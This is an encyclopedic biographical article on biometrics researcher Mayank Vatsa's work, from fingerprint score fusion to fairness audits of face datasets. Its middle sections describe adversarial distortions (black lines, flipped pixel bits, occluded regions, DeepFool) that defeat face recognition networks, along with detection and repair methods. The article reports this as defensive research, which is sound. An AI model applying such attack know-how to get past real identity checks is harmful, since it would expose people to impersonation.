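# Mayank Vatsa: a career in biometrics and trustworthy AI, from West Virginia University to IIT Jodhpur

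## Doctoral work on fingerprint recognition at West Virginia University, to 2008

Mayank Vatsa is an Indian computer scientist and a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur. He works on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by traits such as face, fingerprint or iris, and on "trusted AI", his label for work on robustness, fairness, privacy and explanation. According to IIT Jodhpur's profile page *Mayank Vatsa*, he also led the effort to establish a biometrics journal and contributed to the standards of Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme. His doctoral research addressed the narrower problem of verifying a person from a poor, incomplete or ambiguous fingerprint.

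### How a biometric system decides

A biometric system first enrolls a person. A sensor captures an image of the finger or face, and software separates the useful region from the background, reduces it to a set of measurements called features, and stores them as a template. To verify a claimed identity, the system extracts features from a new sample (the probe) and compares them with the claimed person's stored record (the gallery entry). Singh, Singh and Ross (2019), in *A comprehensive overview of biometric fusion*, identify four modules: sensor, segmentation, feature extraction and decision.

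The comparison produces a match score, which in Vatsa's fingerprint work ranges from 0, a perfect reject, to 1, a perfect accept. Two impressions of the same finger are never identical, so even the right person rarely scores 1, and the designer has to set a threshold above which the system accepts the claim. An impostor who scores above the threshold is a false accept, and a genuine user who scores below it is a false reject. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so an accuracy figure means little without the threshold. Vatsa and his co-authors usually fix the false accept rate at 0.01%, or one impostor attempt in ten thousand, and report the share of genuine attempts that still pass. An accuracy of 90% then means the system rejects one genuine attempt in ten.

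Using more than one source of evidence can lower both error rates at once. In *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, Ross lists the possible sources as several sensors, algorithms, samples, body parts or traits. Vatsa spent most of his doctorate on score fusion, which combines the match scores of several matchers into one decision.

### Two degrees under Afzel Noore

Vatsa had already worked on such a combined system, for face, fingerprint, signature and iris, at IIT Kanpur from July 2002 to July 2004. He then earned a master's in computer science in 2005 and a doctorate in 2008 from the Lane Department of Computer Science and Electrical Engineering at West Virginia University in Morgantown. Afzel Noore chaired both committees, as Noore (2025) records in *Curriculum Vita*, and did the same for Richa Singh, a fellow doctoral student who became Vatsa's most frequent co-author. Noore was an electrical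 engineer who had taught and supervised work on fault-tolerant computing, the design of machines that keep working when a part fails. His stated research interests include making decisions with uncertain, non-ideal or missing data, which is also a fair description of Vatsa's thesis.

Vatsa's master's thesis had earlier explored the same theme with irises. Vatsa (2005), in *Reducing false rejection rate in iris recognition by quality enhancement*, cleaned up iris images, extracted one set of features from the texture and another from the topology of the pattern, and fused the two. Of three fusion methods, the one that learned from examples did best. Tests on four iris databases showed fewer failures to enrol, with about the same accuracy as before.

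### Reading the finer detail of a fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners sort features into three levels. Level 1 is the overall flow of the ridges (loop, whorl, arch), which narrows the search but is not enough to identify a person. Level-2 features are the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Level-3 features are finer details: sweat pores, the exact contours of the ridges, isolated dots, and incipient ridges, which are thin, undeveloped ridges between the main ones. Automatic systems of the time used the first two levels, partly because these need a scan of only 500 pixels per inch, while pores need about 1,000. In *Level-3 Friction Ridge Pattern Analysis*, a talk given a few months before graduation, Vatsa (2008) described the aim of the doctorate as a fast and accurate algorithm that used level 2 and level 3 together.

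The procedure starts by assessing image quality, because dry skin, wet skin or a noisy sensor can produce spurious minutiae. The system has no clean copy of the print for comparison, so Vatsa estimated quality from the print alone with a redundant discrete wavelet transform. This splits an image into a coarse approximation and three bands of detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then repeats the split at further scales without shrinking the image as an ordinary wavelet transform would. Coefficients in the detail bands are large at edges and near zero elsewhere. In the dissertation, Vatsa used these coefficients to derive a quality vector that encodes edges, noise and smoothness. In a later chapter on the same method, *Quality Induced Multiclassifier Fingerprint Verification Using Extended Feature Set* (2014), Vatsa computed the vector block by block and got the best results with blocks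 of 16 by 16 pixels.

A simpler version, with a single number in place of the vector, shows how quality enters the decision. Vatsa, Singh and colleagues (2009), in *Quality-augmented fusion of level-2 and level-3 fingerprint information using DSm theory*, sum the coefficients of each band *i* to get *qᵢ*, give the band a weight *wᵢ* that shrinks as its gradients grow, and take the weighted mean:

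$$Q = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad Q_{norm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{Q-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+1\right]$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *Q* over good training prints. A typical good print is rated 0.5, while ratings of 0 and 1 both mean a bad print. A match score keeps its full value when the print is rated 0.5 and falls in proportion as the rating moves towards 0 or 1, so a print rated 0.17 keeps 34% of its score.

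Next the software has to align the two prints. Skin stretches differently at every touch, so a simple shift and rotation will not line up features as small as pores. In his dissertation, Vatsa therefore aligned the prints first coarsely, with a transformation based on Taylor series, and then finely, with a thin plate spline, which bends one image smoothly until corresponding points meet. To find the level-3 features, he used a fast form of Mumford–Shah curve evolution, in which a curve drawn on the image deforms step by step until it settles on the boundaries between regions of different brightness. The settled curves trace the pores, ridge contours, dots and incipient ridges. The matcher compares these features by Mahalanobis distance, a measure of difference that allows for how much each feature normally varies and how features vary together.

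### Five ways to combine two scores

Each finger then has two match scores, one from minutiae and one from the fine detail. The dissertation proposes five algorithms for combining them.

In *Combining pores and ridges with minutiae for improved fingerprint verification*, Vatsa, Singh and colleagues (2009) represent the geometry of the print using Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into a mesh of triangles that changes little under noise or stretching. They pass eight measurements, based on both the minutiae and the pores and ridges, to a support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes, here genuine and impostor.

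Three more algorithms draw on density estimation, classifier learning and belief models. A density-based method estimates how scores are distributed among genuine pairs and among impostor pairs, then computes which group makes the observed scores more likely. A classifier learns the boundary between the two groups directly. Vatsa, Singh and colleagues (2010) describe weaknesses of both methods in *On the Dynamic Selection of Biometric Fusion Algorithms*. A density model is inaccurate if the scores do not fit the bell curves it assumes, and one without such assumptions needs more genuine scores than a developer usually has. A classifier can overfit, and it performs poorly on kinds of cases missing from its training data, which often include sharp disagreements between two matchers.

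An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to combine matchers that disagree. Suppose the minutiae matcher gives a print 0.2, the pore matcher gives it 0.9, and the threshold is 0.6. The sum rule, here simply the mean, yields 0.55 and rejects the claim. If the print is a fragment with hardly any minutiae, the pores deserve most of the weight, say 0.8 against 0.2, and the fused score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 is accepted. If the print is complete but the sensor blurred the pores, the opposite weights give 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, which is rejected. The match scores are the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on the condition of the image.

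Belief models record the disagreement between matchers, which is lost when their scores are averaged. They treat each score as the weight a matcher puts on "genuine", with the remainder on "impostor". In the example, the matchers agree on genuine with weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and on impostor with weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the other 0.74 is conflict. Ordinary probability has to divide all the weight between the two hypotheses. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows weight on "one or the other", to represent ignorance. Dezert–Smarandache (DSm) theory, on which Vatsa relied, further allows weight on the overlap of the two hypotheses, where genuine and impostor scores mix, and has rules for moving that weight before the final decision.

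The fifth algorithm applies these ideas in sequence. In the version Vatsa and his co-authors published in 2010, a density model converts each score into beliefs, weighted by the matcher's past accuracy. A redistribution rule reassigns conflicting belief to the hypotheses that caused the conflict, in proportion to their weights. An SVM then makes the decision from the resulting likelihood ratio.

### What the fingerprint tests found

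The 2009 DSm paper gives the most complete error rates for fingerprints. Its database came from law enforcement agencies and held 500 classes, each with five rolled prints (the finger rolled from side to side) and five slaps (the finger pressed flat), all at 1,000 pixels per inch. Vatsa and colleagues cropped these images into fragments, some with 5 to 10 minutiae and some with none. The table gives the percentage of genuine attempts accepted at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

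| Method | Rolled | Slap | Fragment, 5–10 minutiae | Fragment, no minutiae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutiae only | 90.04 | 89.91 | 65.52 | 0.00 |
| Pores only | 88.45 | 88.30 | 88.21 | 87.93 |
| Sum rule | 92.76 | 92.07 | 91.38 | 52.40 |
| Sum rule with quality | 96.03 | 95.31 | 94.14 | 55.29 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 96.43 | 95.85 | 95.52 | 87.93 |
| DSm with quality | 97.98 | 97.96 | 97.89 | 91.35 |

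Much of the gain on whole prints comes from taking quality into account at all, which adds more than three points to the plain sum rule. Moving from Dempster–Shafer to DSm adds 1.55 points, or about 23 of the 1,500 rolled test prints. The last column overstates the method's advantage, because the sum rule there averages in a matcher that has no minutiae to compare. Using pores alone would give 87.93%, so the real margin is about three and a half points. Vatsa and his co-authors had crime-scene prints in mind, but their fragments were cropped from rolled and slap prints of varying quality. Cropping reduces the number of minutiae but does not reproduce the cluttered backgrounds that crime-scene prints often have.

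A separate group doubted that elaborate fusion was worth the effort. In *Combining multiple matchers for fingerprint verification* (2022), it used only two simple rules, the sum and the maximum, reasoning that complex trained methods do not clearly outperform simple ones. The maximum beat the sum in all its tests. Vatsa's figures are consistent with much of the group's view. On good whole prints, a sum rule that accounts for image quality comes within two points of the best method, so the case for more complex fusion rests on the bad prints.

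### Choosing the method to suit the print

Vatsa concluded in his dissertation that no fusion method is best in all conditions. An evidence-theoretic form of the sum rule does well under ideal conditions but falters when the scores conflict. Belief models involve ad hoc choices, learned classifiers depend on representative training data, and the sequential algorithm is accurate but slow. He therefore added a framework that chooses the method based on the quality of the image and the characteristics of the features.

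In *Unification of Evidence Theoretic Fusion Algorithms*, Vatsa, Singh and Noore presented two methods for choosing among fusion algorithms, one that uses fixed rules and one in which an SVM learns the choice. A shorter version of the paper won the Honeywell best student paper award at an IEEE biometrics conference in 2007. The US National Institute of Justice partly funded the work. By August 2008, Vatsa had reported tests on 700 classes, with accuracy maintained on partial prints.

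The 2010 paper on dynamic selection applied the framework to faces. Arun Ross, a fusion specialist on the West Virginia faculty, joined Vatsa, Singh and Noore as an author. The system used two face matchers, one based on local texture and the other on a wavelet-like transform with a neural network. It described each image by its quality, lighting and pose. One SVM determined whether a single matcher was enough. If it was, a second SVM selected the matcher; otherwise, a third selected either the sum rule or sequential fusion.

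The test set was large for its day, with more than 116,000 images of 1,194 people from several public databases. At a false accept rate of 0.01%, the better matcher alone reached about 82%, sequential fusion 94.36% and dynamic selection 94.98%. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the last two figures do not differ significantly, and the benefit of dynamic selection was speed. It used a single matcher in 38% of cases, the sum rule in 44% and the slow sequential method in only 18%, so its computing time was roughly that of the sum rule. No fusion rule could do much when both matchers rejected a genuine person. The training set included five images of every subject, so the tests included no one new to the system, which probably improved the results.

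### Hiding a fingerprint in a face

The last part of the dissertation deals with security against someone who tampers with the data, rather than with poor images and conflicting results from matchers, which make recognition less reliable even when users are honest. Vatsa's watermarking system hides a person's level-2 and level-3 fingerprint features in an image of their face. It locates edges and corners in the face to work out how much data the image can hold, embeds the features through the same wavelet transform used for image quality, and adapts the settings to each user. The face stays visible for ordinary recognition, and the fingerprint features can be extracted to check whose face it is.

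Mitra, Noore and their co-authors (2004) had already tried a similar idea. In *Digital watermarking based secure multimodal biometric system*, they hid an iris template in a face image and reported an accuracy of around 96.8% for the combined system. In Vatsa's experiments on a database of faces and fingerprints, the hidden features survived a range of attacks on an image's frequency content and on its shape or position. This kind of watermark protects a record while it is stored or sent between machines, but it doesn't stop someone from presenting a forged trait to the sensor.

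## Faculty years at IIIT-Delhi and the turn to attacks on face recognition, 2009 to 2019

Vatsa joined the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi (IIIT-Delhi) as an assistant professor in 2009. According to a career listing, he became an associate professor in 2015 and a professor in 2019, the year he left for IIT Jodhpur. He held the A.R. Krishnaswamy faculty fellowship and kept ties with West Virginia University through visiting and adjunct posts. His doctoral work had dealt mostly with poor-quality biometric data from honest users. At IIIT-Delhi he turned to faces changed by surgery or disguise, and then to images altered to make a recognition system fail.

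### A joint laboratory and an AI center

Richa Singh also moved from West Virginia to IIIT-Delhi and held a faculty research fellowship there, according to a biography at IIT Jodhpur. The two ran the Image Analysis and Biometrics Lab and supervised doctoral students together. IIT Jodhpur's research database lists Singh as a co-author on about 250 of Vatsa's 255 papers, so readers can hardly tell from the published record who contributed what.

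In April 2016 the Infosys Foundation, the charitable arm of the Indian software company Infosys, promised IIIT-Delhi 24 crore rupees (240 million) over three years to set up the Infosys Centre for Artificial Intelligence on its Okhla campus in Delhi. According to Business Standard's *Infosys Foundation to grant Rs 24 cr to IIIT-Deli for artificial intelligence*, the first head was Srikanth Saripalli, a specialist in robotics and drones who was on sabbatical at the institute. Vatsa headed the center from about 2017 to 2019. The clearest product of his time in charge is the research on adversarial attacks, which the center partly funded. The center's website mentions the risks of AI's advance as well as its everyday uses. Its *Our memories* page also lists past seminars and summer schools, but dates few of them.

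### Faces after plastic surgery

Plastic surgery can change a person's features between the photograph they enrolled with and one taken years later. Because it may happen only once, examples are harder for a developer to collect in advance than examples of changes in lighting, pose and expression. Singh, Vatsa and Noore published a preliminary study of the problem, *Effect of Plastic Surgery on Face Recognition*, in 2009. In 2010, Bhatt, Bharadwaj and colleagues, including Vatsa, Singh and Noore, published a fuller study, *Plastic surgery*, for which they assembled a database of 900 people and measured the effect of surgery on face recognition.

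Aggarwal, Biswas and colleagues (2012) at the University of Notre Dame describe the result as a 25–30% drop in rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person tops the list of candidates. They also note that the photographs from before and after surgery differ in camera and shooting conditions. Part of the drop may therefore come from the photography rather than the surgery.

*Face recognition and plastic surgery*, a companion paper by Bhatt, Bharadwaj, Singh and Vatsa, discusses the social and ethical side of the problem. Some people have surgery to avoid identification, a motive described at the start of a later report, *Recognizing surgically altered face images* (Bhatt, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2012). Others have it to repair an injury or correct a defect, and the image doesn't show why a person had surgery. A bank or border agency could ask people to report an operation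 and enroll again, but they would then have to disclose their medical history to get access. Researchers face a similar problem, since a database of faces before and after surgery also records who had an operation.

### Disguises in the laboratory and on the internet

Early results on recognizing disguised faces looked good because the test images were easy. The AR dataset of 1998, which many groups used, has about 3,200 images of 126 people, but the only disguises are sunglasses and scarves. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020), an overview by the group, reports that an algorithm by Singh, Vatsa and Noore had reached almost 95% accuracy on one such constrained dataset by 2009.

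Dhamecha, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Recognizing Disguised Faces*, built a more varied set at IIIT-Delhi. It has 681 images of 75 volunteers, who chose their own disguises from wigs, beards, glasses, turbans, veils and surgical masks. Vatsa models several disguises in the paper's opening illustration. Four groups of 100 people looked at eight pairs of faces each and marked every pair as the same person or not. Two of the groups came from the volunteers' own department, one came from another Indian city, and one consisted of Chinese participants. Judges who knew the faces correctly matched more pairs of the same person than strangers did, but they wrongly matched different people about as often. The Chinese judges did not do significantly worse than the Indian strangers.

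The same paper presents an algorithm that ignores the covered parts of a face. It divides the face into 25 patches and describes each by its brightness and texture. An SVM, a type of trained classifier Vatsa had used for fingerprints, labels each patch as face or accessory, and the matcher compares only the patches labeled as face in both pictures. Dhamecha and colleagues found that this could outperform a popular commercial system. The labeling was its weak point. When the SVM was set to make both kinds of labeling error equally often, it discarded 15% of the usable patches and recognition got worse, because losing a usable patch harms recognition more than removing a covered one helps.

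Volunteers wearing props are still a poor substitute for people who are really trying to hide or imitate someone. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset, Disguised Faces in the Wild, of 11,157 images of 1,000 people. The images of 925 people came from the internet, and those of the other 75 came from the earlier study. Each person has a plain frontal photograph and at least one disguised one. For 874 of them, the dataset also includes pictures of impersonators, 4,440 in all, which no earlier disguise dataset had offered.

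The dataset has three tests. The impersonation test measures whether a system rejects people who resemble the target, whether deliberately or by chance. The obfuscation test measures whether it accepts the right person despite a hat, veil or heavy makeup. The third test uses all the image pairs. The group released the data as a competition at CVPR 2018, a major computer vision conference. More than 100 teams registered, and the paper describes 12 entries, from universities and from companies such as Bytedance. In a successor competition, DFW2019, the best teams verified faces well at the more lenient false accept rates. Most of the people in the 2018 set are famous adults of Caucasian or Indian ethnicity, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system works on anyone else. Public training data for face recognition also includes many celebrities, so some entrants' systems may have been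 trained on the same people.

### Black lines that defeat a neural network

Vatsa's group worked on both disguises, which change a person's appearance before the camera takes the picture, and digital attacks, which change the picture before the software processes it. Between 2016 and 2018, the group also published detectors for silicone masks, latex masks and retouched photographs.

By then, leading face recognition systems used deep neural networks, which learn their own features from large collections of photographs. These networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers usually compute these changes from the network's internal workings. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Goswami, Ratha and colleagues set out to show that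 much cruder methods also work. Nalini Ratha was then at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in the United States. Gaurav Goswami, who held an IBM doctoral fellowship, and Akshay Agarwal worked with Vatsa and Singh at IIIT-Delhi.

The team used five distortions that need no knowledge of the network. One draws thin black lines across the image. Another flips the most significant bits of random pixels, which makes them much lighter or darker. The other three black out the forehead and brows, a band across the eyes, or the area a beard would cover. The team applied each distortion to half the images in two public databases, then tested four deep networks and a commercial matcher that does not use deep learning. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs accepted on the PaSC database (4,688 frontal images of 293 people) at a false accept rate of 1%, a hundred times the rate in Vatsa's fingerprint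 papers.

| System | Clean | Black lines | Bit noise | Forehead | Eyes | Beard area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

Lines and noise reduced every network's performance more than the commercial matcher's. Despite its larger drop, L-CSSE, a network that Vatsa and Singh had helped design, accepted more genuine pairs with black lines on the images than the commercial matcher did on clean ones. The commercial matcher lost the most when the beard area was covered, and it accepted nobody with a band across the eyes. Goswami and colleagues also tried two existing attacks that, unlike the simple distortions, use the network's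 internals, and found that the distortions did about as much damage.

The VGG-Face figures suggest that black lines could let strangers in as well as shut genuine users out. With half the images distorted, about a quarter of the pairs consisted of two clean pictures. At the original threshold, those pairs alone would have produced an acceptance rate of about 13.6% (a quarter of 54.3%), but black lines cut the rate to 3.2%. The threshold must have risen to hold false accepts at 1%, which means that distorted pictures of different people had begun to match each other. A system in service keeps its threshold fixed, so it could accept those false matches.

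A human guard would notice black lines across a photograph, but an unattended system might miss them. A standard face detector still detected about 60% of the distorted faces.

### Detecting an attack from the inner layers

A network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the output of the previous one into a new list of numbers. Goswami and colleagues reasoned that an attack that changes the final result must also disturb the lists along the way. They ran 40,000 undistorted faces from another database, Multi-PIE, through the network and averaged the response of every unit in every layer. For a new image *I*, they then measured how far layer *i* departs from its average with the Canberra distance:

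$$\Psi_i(I) = \sum_z \frac{|\phi_i(I)_z - \mu_{iz}|}{|\phi_i(I)_z| + |\mu_{iz}|}$$

Here *φᵢ(I)_z* is the response of unit *z* and *μ_iz* is that unit's average. The denominator scales each change by the sum of the response and the average. If a unit averages 10 and now responds with 11, it adds 1/21, or about 0.05. If a unit averages 0.1 and now responds with 1.1, it adds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The same change therefore adds much more when a unit's average response is low.

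VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances. The team trained an SVM on 10,000 clean and 10,000 distorted Multi-PIE faces to learn which patterns of distance indicate an attack, then tested it on the other databases. With VGG-Face, it classified at least 99.7% of PaSC images correctly for every distortion. On MEDS, a set of 858 frontal images with more extreme lighting, its accuracy was 84–87%, partly because it mistook very bright or dark pictures for attacks. Two published detectors scored between 62% and 88% on the same tests. The distance from the most informative layer alone was enough to classify 95.8% of PaSC images correctly, so these distortions evidently have a large effect on that layer.

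### Repairing recognition with selective dropout

A system could simply reject every suspicious image, but it would then turn away genuine users with bad photographs. The team's alternative was selective dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units while a network is training, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Selective dropout switches off chosen filters, the small pattern detectors inside a layer, when the network is in use. To choose them, the team compared each filter's response to a distorted image *Iₖ* with its response to the clean version *I′ₖ*, and added up the differences over the training images:

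$$\epsilon_{ij} = \sum_k \lVert \phi_{ij}(I_k) - \phi_{ij}(I'_k) \rVert$$

A high value means distortion strongly affects filter *j* of layer *i*. The method picks the layers with the highest totals and sets the weights of their most sensitive filters to zero. It also smooths the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. Only images the detector has flagged are treated this way.

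The journal version, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), added the MBGC database and more attacks. The table again gives the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1%. The MBGC rows use that database's 20-kilobyte images.

| Attack | Database | Network | Clean | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
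| Five distortions | PaSC | LightCNN | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 |
| Five distortions | PaSC | VGG-Face | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 |
| Five distortions | MEDS | LightCNN | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 |
| Five distortions | MEDS | VGG-Face | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 |
| Five distortions | MBGC | LightCNN | 88.5 | 75.9 | 86.4 |
| Five distortions | MBGC | VGG-Face | 52.7 | 44.3 | 50.3 |
| DeepFool | PaSC | VGG-Face | 54.3 | 28.6 | 28.8 |

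The repair recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the loss on PaSC and MEDS, and most of the loss on MBGC, where the distortions had done far less harm. For VGG-Face on PaSC, smoothing with the median filter alone raised acceptance from 14.6% to 19.4%, nearly half of the total gain. The best setting in that case disabled 5% of the network's filters in three layers, while disabling 10% gave a slightly worse result than the median filter alone.

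The most discouraging result is in the last row, where selective dropout recovered only 0.2 of the 25.7 points lost to DeepFool. This attack computes a barely visible change that pushes an image just across the boundary between two of the network's classes.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The SVM's high detection scores were for types of attack it had been trained on, but a real attacker could use another type. For the 2019 paper, Goswami and colleagues therefore trained the detector on all but one type of attack and tested it on the one they had left out. Its accuracy dropped to between 50.6% and 63.6%, when guessing would score about 50%. They stress that two rival detectors scored lower, at 32–47%, and conclude that theirs generalizes better. This comparison is weak support for the method, because a two-way detector that is right 32% of the time would be right 68% of the time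 if its answers were reversed. The tests also included no attacks designed to fool the detector itself.

Researchers now focus their tests on unfamiliar attacks. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave competitors examples of ten attacks, then scored their systems on hidden data containing four attacks, three of them new. The organizers created the attacks on a separate network because an outsider rarely has access to the target system. Two of the new attacks, black grid lines and flipped significant bits, were kinds of distortion that Vatsa's group had used in 2018.

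Detection has improved a great deal since then. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean images, although every entrant had more trouble with grid lines than with the other attacks. Keeping recognition accurate under attack remains much harder. Grid lines blocked a genuine match in 71% of attempts against the system that won that part of the contest, and flipped bits did so in 82%. An attack computed from a network's gradients succeeded only 14% of the time. The winning system's defense was a simple blur, which removes fine computed noise but leaves thick or high-contrast marks.

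### The Swarnajayanti Fellowship and the doctoral students

In November 2018 the Indian government's Department of Science and Technology announced that Vatsa was one of 14 scientists to receive a Swarnajayanti Fellowship. His project for the five-year award dealt with the robustness and fairness of face recognition. The 2019 journal paper lists the fellowship among its funding sources. Students in the group were also moving towards fairness. Maneet Singh, the first author of the 2018 disguise paper, won a Facebook research award in 2019 for a project on bias in face recognition across India's regions, according to Singh's page *Honors and Awards*.

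Vatsa and Ratha kept working together after Vatsa left Delhi and Ratha left IBM. Ratha's University at Buffalo publication list, *Adversarial Robustness and Deepfake Detection*, includes 16 papers with Vatsa from 2019 to 2024. One of them, from 2021, presents a detector meant to work regardless of the database, attack or model, a property the 2019 detector lacked. Agarwal is the first author of that paper and of 12 others on the list. Agarwal defended a prize-winning doctoral thesis under Vatsa and Singh in December 2020, about a year after Vatsa moved to Jodhpur.

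## Trusted AI, deepfakes and public policy at IIT Jodhpur, 2019 to 2026

Vatsa became a professor at IIT Jodhpur, in the state of Rajasthan, in December 2019. From May 2020 he also directed iHub Drishti, a government technology hub for computer vision and augmented and virtual reality. According to a career listing, he ran the hub until June 2023 and also served as dean of corporate relations from September 2021, then as dean of research and development from September 2022 to June 2023. IIT Jodhpur's profile of him confirms the professorship and that he helped form the hub, but does not mention the deanships.

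Richa Singh also moved to Jodhpur, and their joint research broadened. A publication index lists at least 376 papers by Vatsa from 2002 to 2025. Some recent ones are on lung disease, child malnutrition and bird flocks, but the most frequent topics are bias, deepfakes and machine unlearning (removing chosen data or concepts from a trained model), along with the older topics of recognition and attacks.

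### Why accuracy is not enough

Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2020) set out the program behind this work in *Trustworthy AI*, a short tutorial paper for a data science conference in Bangalore. They list six requirements for an AI system: fairness between groups, decisions that people can understand, resistance to attack, privacy and security, a clear record of where its data and model came from, and "decency".

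Singh and her co-authors object to accuracy as the only measure because an average can hide large differences in performance. A system that is right 95% of the time could be right 99% of the time for four-fifths of its users and only 79% of the time for the rest. The average also doesn't show how the system handles altered images, such as the faces with black lines that had defeated recognition networks in 2018. Users who don't know the training data and test conditions cannot tell whether the figure applies to their own case. Singh and her co-authors also argue that in policing or medicine, a decision without an explanation is unacceptable however often the system is right.

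Most of the list overlaps with the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which the tutorial quotes. None of the six items corresponds to the EU's first requirement, human oversight. The tutorial adds decency, prompted by chatbots that had given offensive answers. It proposes a variant of the Turing test in which an evaluator asks a question without knowing whether a decent person or a machine will answer, then judges whether the reply is correct and whether it is decent. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell it from the person. The result depends heavily on the evaluator's idea of decency, and the tutorial lists measuring decency and trustworthiness as an open problem.

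### Networks that have seen only one group

People recognize faces of their own race and age group more easily than others. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) ran 36 experiments on four neural networks to look for a similar effect. Shruti Nagpal was a doctoral student of Vatsa and Singh in Delhi. In the simplest experiments, the team trained a small network, LightCNN-9, from scratch on faces of one of two races and tested it on both. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1%.

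| Training faces | Tested on white faces | Tested on Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| White only | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| Black only | 28.9 | 84.3 |

The white faces all came from one database, Multi-PIE, and the Black faces from another, MORPH, so the networks may have learned features of the cameras and studios as well as of race. Nagpal and colleagues checked this on white faces from the internet. The network trained on Black faces did about 22% worse on these than the one trained on white faces, compared with 64% worse on Multi-PIE. The effect is therefore real, but the databases probably account for much of its size in the table.

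The team also mapped which parts of the image each network used most. The network trained on Black faces relied mainly on the lips and the area above the eyes, while the one trained on white faces used the whole face, especially its outline. A network trained on both used both sets of regions. Psychologists have reported similar differences in how people of the two races describe and identify faces, and Nagpal and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing human bias might also work for networks. The resemblance is weak support for that idea, because a network trained without examples of a group will do badly on that group whether or not it works like a brain.

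Commercial systems are rarely trained on faces of one race alone. Three larger networks, already trained on 10 million or more images, performed well on both races but still had difficulty across age groups. The journal version, *In-Group Bias in Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition Models*, appeared in 2023 with Ratha as a fifth author. The figures above are from the 2019 preprint.

None of these race experiments used Indian faces. An independent audit of face-processing tools on Indian faces, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that age estimates were off by more than ten years in 14.3% to 42.2% of cases, and that conclusions from other countries did not carry over well.

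Vatsa's group then looked for bias at other points in the process. *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (2021) examined whether a model that seems fair on clean images becomes unfair on distorted ones. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), partly funded by Vatsa's Swarnajayanti Fellowship, studied the earlier step of finding a face in an image.

### Scoring the datasets

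If narrow training data produces biased networks, a developer could check the data for bias before training. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) devised a way to score datasets for this purpose in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*. Vatsa was the corresponding author, and three of the seven authors worked at Meta. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

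The fairness score covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age:

$$F = \sum_i r_i v_i + l, \qquad r_i = \frac{|s_i|}{|S_i|}, \qquad v_i = -\frac{1}{\ln |s_i|}\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

For each characteristic *i*, *rᵢ* is the share of the predefined groups *Sᵢ* that appear in the dataset, and *vᵢ* measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups present, where *p_ij* is the share of images in group *j*. The last term, *l*, is the label score, which is 1 if people described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier assigned the labels and 0.33 if an observer guessed from the picture. The maximum total score is 5.

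A dataset with equal numbers of men and women scores 2/3 for sex, because the scale has a third category, "other". An 80–20 split would lower that to 0.48. If the dataset also covers three of the nine ethnic groups equally, it gains another 0.33, and labels from a classifier bring the total to 1.67. DiveFace, which Mittal and colleagues single out as a dataset that is supposed to be fair but scores badly, has 1.66. A low score can therefore mean that a dataset is unbalanced, or only that its makers recorded few characteristics. The label ratings are also debatable. Mittal and colleagues rank classifiers above human observers because classifiers are more consistent, but a classifier can be consistently wrong about one group, which is the fault the audit is meant to expose.

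A dataset's privacy score starts at 6 and loses a point for each kind of revealing annotation: names, sensitive attributes such as race, accessories, identifying objects such as credit cards, location, and medical conditions. For regulatory compliance, a dataset gets one point each for institutional approval, the consent of the people shown, and a way for them to have their data corrected or removed. The team gave these points only for what the dataset's documentation explicitly stated.

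The audit covered 52 face datasets and eight chest X-ray datasets. The average fairness score was 0.96 out of 5, and 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less. The average compliance score was 0.58 out of 3. The table shows some of the face datasets. The overall figure is the mean of the three scores, each divided by its maximum.

| Dataset | Fairness (max. 5) | Privacy (max. 6) | Compliance (max. 3) | Overall |
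|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 |
| IISc Indian Face Dataset | 1.06 | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| UTKFace | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.57 |
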